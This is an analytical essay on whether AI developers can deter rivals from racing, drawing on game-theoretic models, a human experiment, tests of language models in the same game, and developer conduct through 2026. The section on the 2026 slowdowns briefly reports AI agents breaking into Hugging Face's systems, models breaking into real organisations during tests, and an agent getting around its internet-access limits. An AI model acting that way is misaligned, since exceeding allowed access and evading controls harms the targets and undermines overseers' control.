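In the example, when H is 100, a developer deploys if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy. When H is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a developer that thinks its rival might hold back. The paper notes that under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. It also mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers can cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes the choice before a race has begun, whereas in the paper's own model each developer assumes that its rival is already racing.

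The cancellation also requires both developers' AGI to be equally safe. As noted earlier, a developer that believes its own AGI is safer is more eager to deploy first. By the same formula, a follower that knows its AGI is less safe than the leader's is less eager to do so. If the follower's AGI is 70% likely to be safe and the leader's 80%, the follower gains 0.7V − I − 0.1H by going first. With V = 20 and I = 8, this is 1 if H is 50 and −4 if H is 100, so the larger catastrophe deters it. Safety spending by the leader can therefore still deter the follower in this model, if the follower accepts that the leader's AGI is safer.

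Sharing the prize also helps, but the loser's share has to be large. Under the paper's formula, when H = 100, the loser must get about 42% of the prize before the developers wait as long as a planner who counts the harm to both. When H = 1,000, the loser must get 49%.

Although the value of AGI changes randomly over time in the model, the results come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment. The paper describes how a race would develop only informally. It argues that if a leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader can ignore the rival and wait until deployment makes sense. But a follower that learns the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to avoid certain defeat. This follower resembles the hostile one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, except that it gambles because time is running out.

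### What a wider gap does

The models disagree about whether a wide gap makes a race safer:

| Model | Follower far behind | Follower close behind | Follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh (pacing equilibrium) | It races, and so does the leader unless the hazard is very high | It races, and the leader may wait for it | Both hold back, unless safety is too far behind |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, moderate enmity | It waits | It waits | Risk may rise |
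| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, high enmity | It waits if its technology hardly works | It may deploy unsafe technology | It becomes more careful |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The leader can take its time if it can verify the gap | Each deploys as soon as the prize covers the cost, unless it expects restraint | No change |

Currie's one-choice model agrees most closely with the first half of the last row, since a leader that is far ahead can slow to the social optimum and still win. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does the opposite because the race has no finish. A wider lead brings it more profit every year, and it would gradually lose that lead if it slowed down.

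The better description depends on what being ahead is worth. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic if companies behind the frontier can still sell their products and nobody ever wins outright. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that believes the first powerful AI will decide everything is closer to the follower in the other two papers. Such a government has more reason to gamble than a company that earns a steady income from second place.

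The disagreement matters for a developer that wants to get far ahead now so that it can be careful later. In Currie's model, this plan works once the gap is wide enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that got far ahead would no longer be willing to give up its lead. With a hazard of 10%, a leader at the threshold would slow down if the follower were two years behind, but not if it were three years behind.

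## Evidence from experiments and from AI developers

Theoretical models make different predictions about what a follower does when it falls behind. Two experiments have put players in that position, one with people and one with language models, and the conduct of AI companies since 2024 provides some observational evidence. Some followers have left the race, but nobody has documented one that left because it judged the leader's AI safe enough or overtaking too dangerous.

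### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for the two-player race described at the start, and 340 completed it. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

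Each round paid both players 1 unit if they both chose the safe step and 2 units if they both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The unsafe step therefore paid 1.4 units more, whatever the opponent did. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

The danger applied only to a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe step, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules give these expected earnings:

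| Choices over nine rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe (each player) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe (each player) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe (unsafe player) | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against always safe (unsafe player) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Two players do much better by both staying safe than by both being unsafe, except when the maximum risk is 10%. But a single unsafe step is enough to beat a player who always stays safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe step in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to 99. A player who falls half a step behind a safe opponent can also draw level by taking one unsafe step.

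Participants chose the unsafe step 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The 10% group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later, and 67 of its 97 analysed participants were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

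This result counts against deterrence through danger, which requires a follower to hold back when overtaking gets riskier. The experiment's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, predicts a much stronger reaction. For its main setting, *Humans Are More Diverse* reports a predicted fall in unsafe choices from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The researchers could match what people did only by assuming that earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread. Participants could lose only a few pounds, though, so their indifference to the risk may not carry over to a catastrophe.

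### Whether falling behind made people reckless

The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development. The support for this comes from a regression that the researchers had not planned in advance, and it depends on what the players did in the previous round. If a participant who was level with the opponent would choose the unsafe step half the time, the coefficients in the fullest version of the regression imply:

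| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe step when one step ahead | Chance when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 43% | 57% |
| Participant safe, opponent unsafe | 48% | 52% |
| Participant unsafe, opponent safe | 54% | 46% |
| Both unsafe | 55% | 45% |

After a round in which both participants had been safe, a participant who was behind was more likely to choose the unsafe step, by 14 percentage points in this example. After a round in which the participant had been unsafe, the pattern was reversed. The first result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out each participant's first choice. In a simpler regression that ignores how these factors interact, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

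Part of the difficulty is that unsafe steps put people ahead, so people who like risk are often in the lead and often choose the unsafe step again. This hides any tendency for people to become more careful when they are ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* finds in the same data that winners chose the unsafe step 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that players take more risks when they fall behind a safe opponent, but it does not support the general claim in the title.

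The opponent's last choice mattered more. Among participants who had just been safe and would otherwise choose the unsafe step half the time, the chance of an unsafe choice was about 65% if the opponent had just been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. If people do copy each other, a leader that stays safe might keep its follower safe too, but the follower would still be in the race.

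Nobody could leave this race, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The leader also had no separate safety budget that it could use to reassure its rival. Losers never suffered a setback, so a participant who had accepted defeat could still earn an extra 1.4 each round by choosing the unsafe step. Someone far behind might therefore choose the unsafe step either to catch up or because they had stopped trying to win.

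A proper test would give one player a head start and a safety budget that the other could see. A catastrophe would wipe out both players' earnings, and the follower could leave at any time with a loser's share of the prize.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on the game, with 60 player records for each model in the two-player version. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe step 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

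The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe step almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, as a follower would if danger could deter it. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the maximum risk. The best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next choice was its opponent's previous one, as it was for people.

The researchers also ran races between three to five copies of the same model. Some copies received a short description of the company's executive as cautious or as willing to take risks:

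| Model and description | Unsafe choices when in the lead | Unsafe choices when last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious executive | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 87% |

Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, it took more risks when it was in the lead. The paper's explanation is that a copy that often chooses the unsafe step tends to end up in front, which also complicates the human data. The description affected risk-taking far more than position did. In the models tested with the full range of descriptions, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking description than with the most cautious one.

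It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. The seven models may be better at this, but a model can make a sensible-looking sequence of choices without having worked out whether catching up is worthwhile. The result is also weak evidence about real companies because it changes so much with one sentence about an executive.

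### Developers that left the race

In 2024, several companies stopped trying to build the most advanced models. Adept, an American start-up, announced in June that its original plan would have required it to focus much of its attention on raising money for its models. It decided to concentrate on AI agents for businesses instead, and Amazon hired its co-founders. Microsoft hired most of the staff of another start-up, Inflection, in March, and Inflection's new chief executive told TechCrunch in November that the company would not compete to build the next generation of models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also turned to helping businesses and governments use AI, after its chief executive concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

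These exits fit deterrence through capabilities investment in one respect, because the leaders' spending had made it very expensive to keep up. None of the three cited the danger of overtaking or confidence in the leader's safety as a reason for its decision.

A company that runs out of money has not necessarily been deterred, since it may want to continue but be unable to persuade investors to fund it. The leaders have deterred those investors if they refuse because the leaders are too far ahead, but not if they refuse because they doubt that anyone will profit from training models. Adept's explanation is compatible with either reason. Aleph Alpha's sounds more like a change of strategy, since it concerned what customers would pay for.

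It is also doubtful that these exits made the race less intense. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's AI business, and Adept's founders joined Amazon's work on advanced AI. Microsoft and Amazon could afford far more computing power than the start-ups. In the models, the leader has one fewer rival when a follower gives up, but in these cases the followers' most important people joined richer competitors.

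### Developers that stayed

Most of the serious followers stayed in the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that in November 2026 the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier in 2026.

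Some patent-race models predict that a small lead is enough to make a rival drop out. But AI companies that are months behind keep competing, probably in part because they can still earn money by selling their products, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. They are also close enough that their next AI model might put them in front.

Planned spending also shows little sign that the leaders' investment discouraged Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Tom's Hardware (2026) put their combined planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. That total overstates how hard they are racing, because they also rent computing power to other developers, including the leaders.

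### Export controls and the follower's costs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest real counterpart to the follower's higher compute cost in Currie's two-budget model. If the leader and the follower each spend 4% of output on capabilities, and the other values are those used earlier, the leader gets powerful AI after 5.1 years. The follower gets it after 6.3 years if it pays 1.6 times as much for compute, and after 8.1 years if it pays 3 times as much.

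A lag of 6 to 12 months would correspond to a cost ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.5. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers may not spend the same share of output and can learn from American research. But after four years of restrictions, the gap was far shorter than the three years that a cost ratio of 3 would produce.

The controls did hurt the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it kept developing models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version with slower connections that Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States banned exports of the H800 as well in October 2023. Much of the report describes ways to save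 computing power and work around the slow connections.

Saving computing power is profitable with or without the controls, so we can't conclude that they spurred DeepSeek to become more efficient. They do give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, which could weaken the controls over time. But Chinese developers might have been closer to the frontier, or ahead of it, if they could have bought any chip they wanted. The evidence is therefore compatible with the controls having slowed the follower without persuading it to give up, in which case it would speed up if the controls ended.

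Controls might also make the follower more determined by convincing it that the leader would treat it badly after winning. In Currie's one-choice model, a leader facing an enmity of 0.3 can slow its pace from 140 to 84 if its lead widens from 1.8 to 2.5. If whatever widened the lead also raised enmity to 0.4, the leader would need a pace of 147, slightly more than before. Nobody has measured how the controls affected enmity, so we can't tell whether they moved the United States and China closer to deterrence or further away.

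### Pauses that depend on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, in force since February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

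This follows the logic of Currie's one-choice model, where only a leader that is far ahead can move at the socially optimal pace, but it reassures followers poorly. A follower close enough to consider overtaking is also the one that can least rely on the leader to stop. In the earlier example of a leader that might break its safety promise, even a small doubt made the follower race.

A follower that is very afraid of a catastrophe might stay back so that the leader can be careful without losing its lead. For this to work, the follower would need to know how large a lead counts as significant and value the leader's caution more than its own chance of winning. American companies are only a few months apart, so it is not obvious that any of them has a significant lead.

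The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, included a similar exception. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. One reckless rival could thus lead a more careful company to lower its standards, but a leader that wants followers to trust its safety needs standards that hold even when a rival is reckless.

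In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to slow or pause AI development internationally. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the proposal would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Whatever the motive, a company that waits for its rivals to join is not relying on its own caution to get them to slow down.

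### What prompted the slowdowns of 2026

Developers slowed down at times in the second half of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described an apparent lull in August and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. He also mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before release. Companies that expect such vetting may hold models back regardless of what their rivals do.

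The companies' own accidents are a more direct explanation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

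Anthropic made temporary changes of its own in August. Fortune (2026) quotes former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. His objection also matters for deterrence, because a rival can't plan around a pause that might end at any time.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces that decision to an incident on 20 September,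 so the pause may not have been a response to the calls for a slower pace.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it slowed | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Some model training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Some riskier training and outside cyber tests | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
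| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment, with no incident |

No developer in these cases gave a rival's restraint as its reason. The first three cases are more like the warning shots discussed earlier, since an accident made a company more careful for a while. They also show that a developer will sometimes slow down in a close race, which a company that wants to win would never do in the simplest models.

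### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, is the best test so far of how rivals respond to voluntary caution. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The six-week delay equals about half of the lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind.

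Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on 22 September and 9 November. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have noticed no slowdown.

One reason to believe in the delay, which the commentary accepts, is that Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The filing warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with its competitors. A stock-market listing may make some claims about safety spending more credible, because the company now has to answer to investors if they are untrue. The listing doesn't commit Anthropic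 to finishing the work, since the company decides for itself when security and alignment are good enough.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Two weeks is too short to change a follower's decision much, though such a rule could be useful practice for a longer wait.

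The response of rivals is clearer in an earlier case. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If Anthropic's lead shrank while it waited, its rivals must have slowed down less than it did. They may still have slowed a little, like the rival in the two-firm example that partly matches a promise of caution, but there is no record of how fast they would have moved otherwise.

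### Copying, cooperation and law

By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's. The heads of other laboratories spoke out on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control, and Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation. These are proposals for everyone to slow down together. A few days is also too short to judge whether a rival will respond to a delay that runs until January.

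Rivals have been more willing to match Anthropic's openness than its pace. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. A company loses much less of its lead by hosting evaluators than by pausing. If both companies keep their promises, each will be better able to check whether the other has slowed.

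Amodei says safety practices can also spread through hiring. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives a leader a reason to spend on safety, but the follower responds by becoming a safer competitor rather than giving up. The commentary objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race too.

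*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation rather than relying on example alone. Ya Libnan lists what the essay suggests to Congress, including independent audits, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A leader would need such a law less if it expected its own caution to hold back its rivals. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement, although the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

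Such a law could make it harder to recognise deterrence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a similar worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen them just as others are trying to catch up. Suppose an audit costs $50 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. If the smaller company stopped training frontier models because of that cost, the leader's spending on safety or capabilities would not have deterred it, even if the leader had lobbied for the law.
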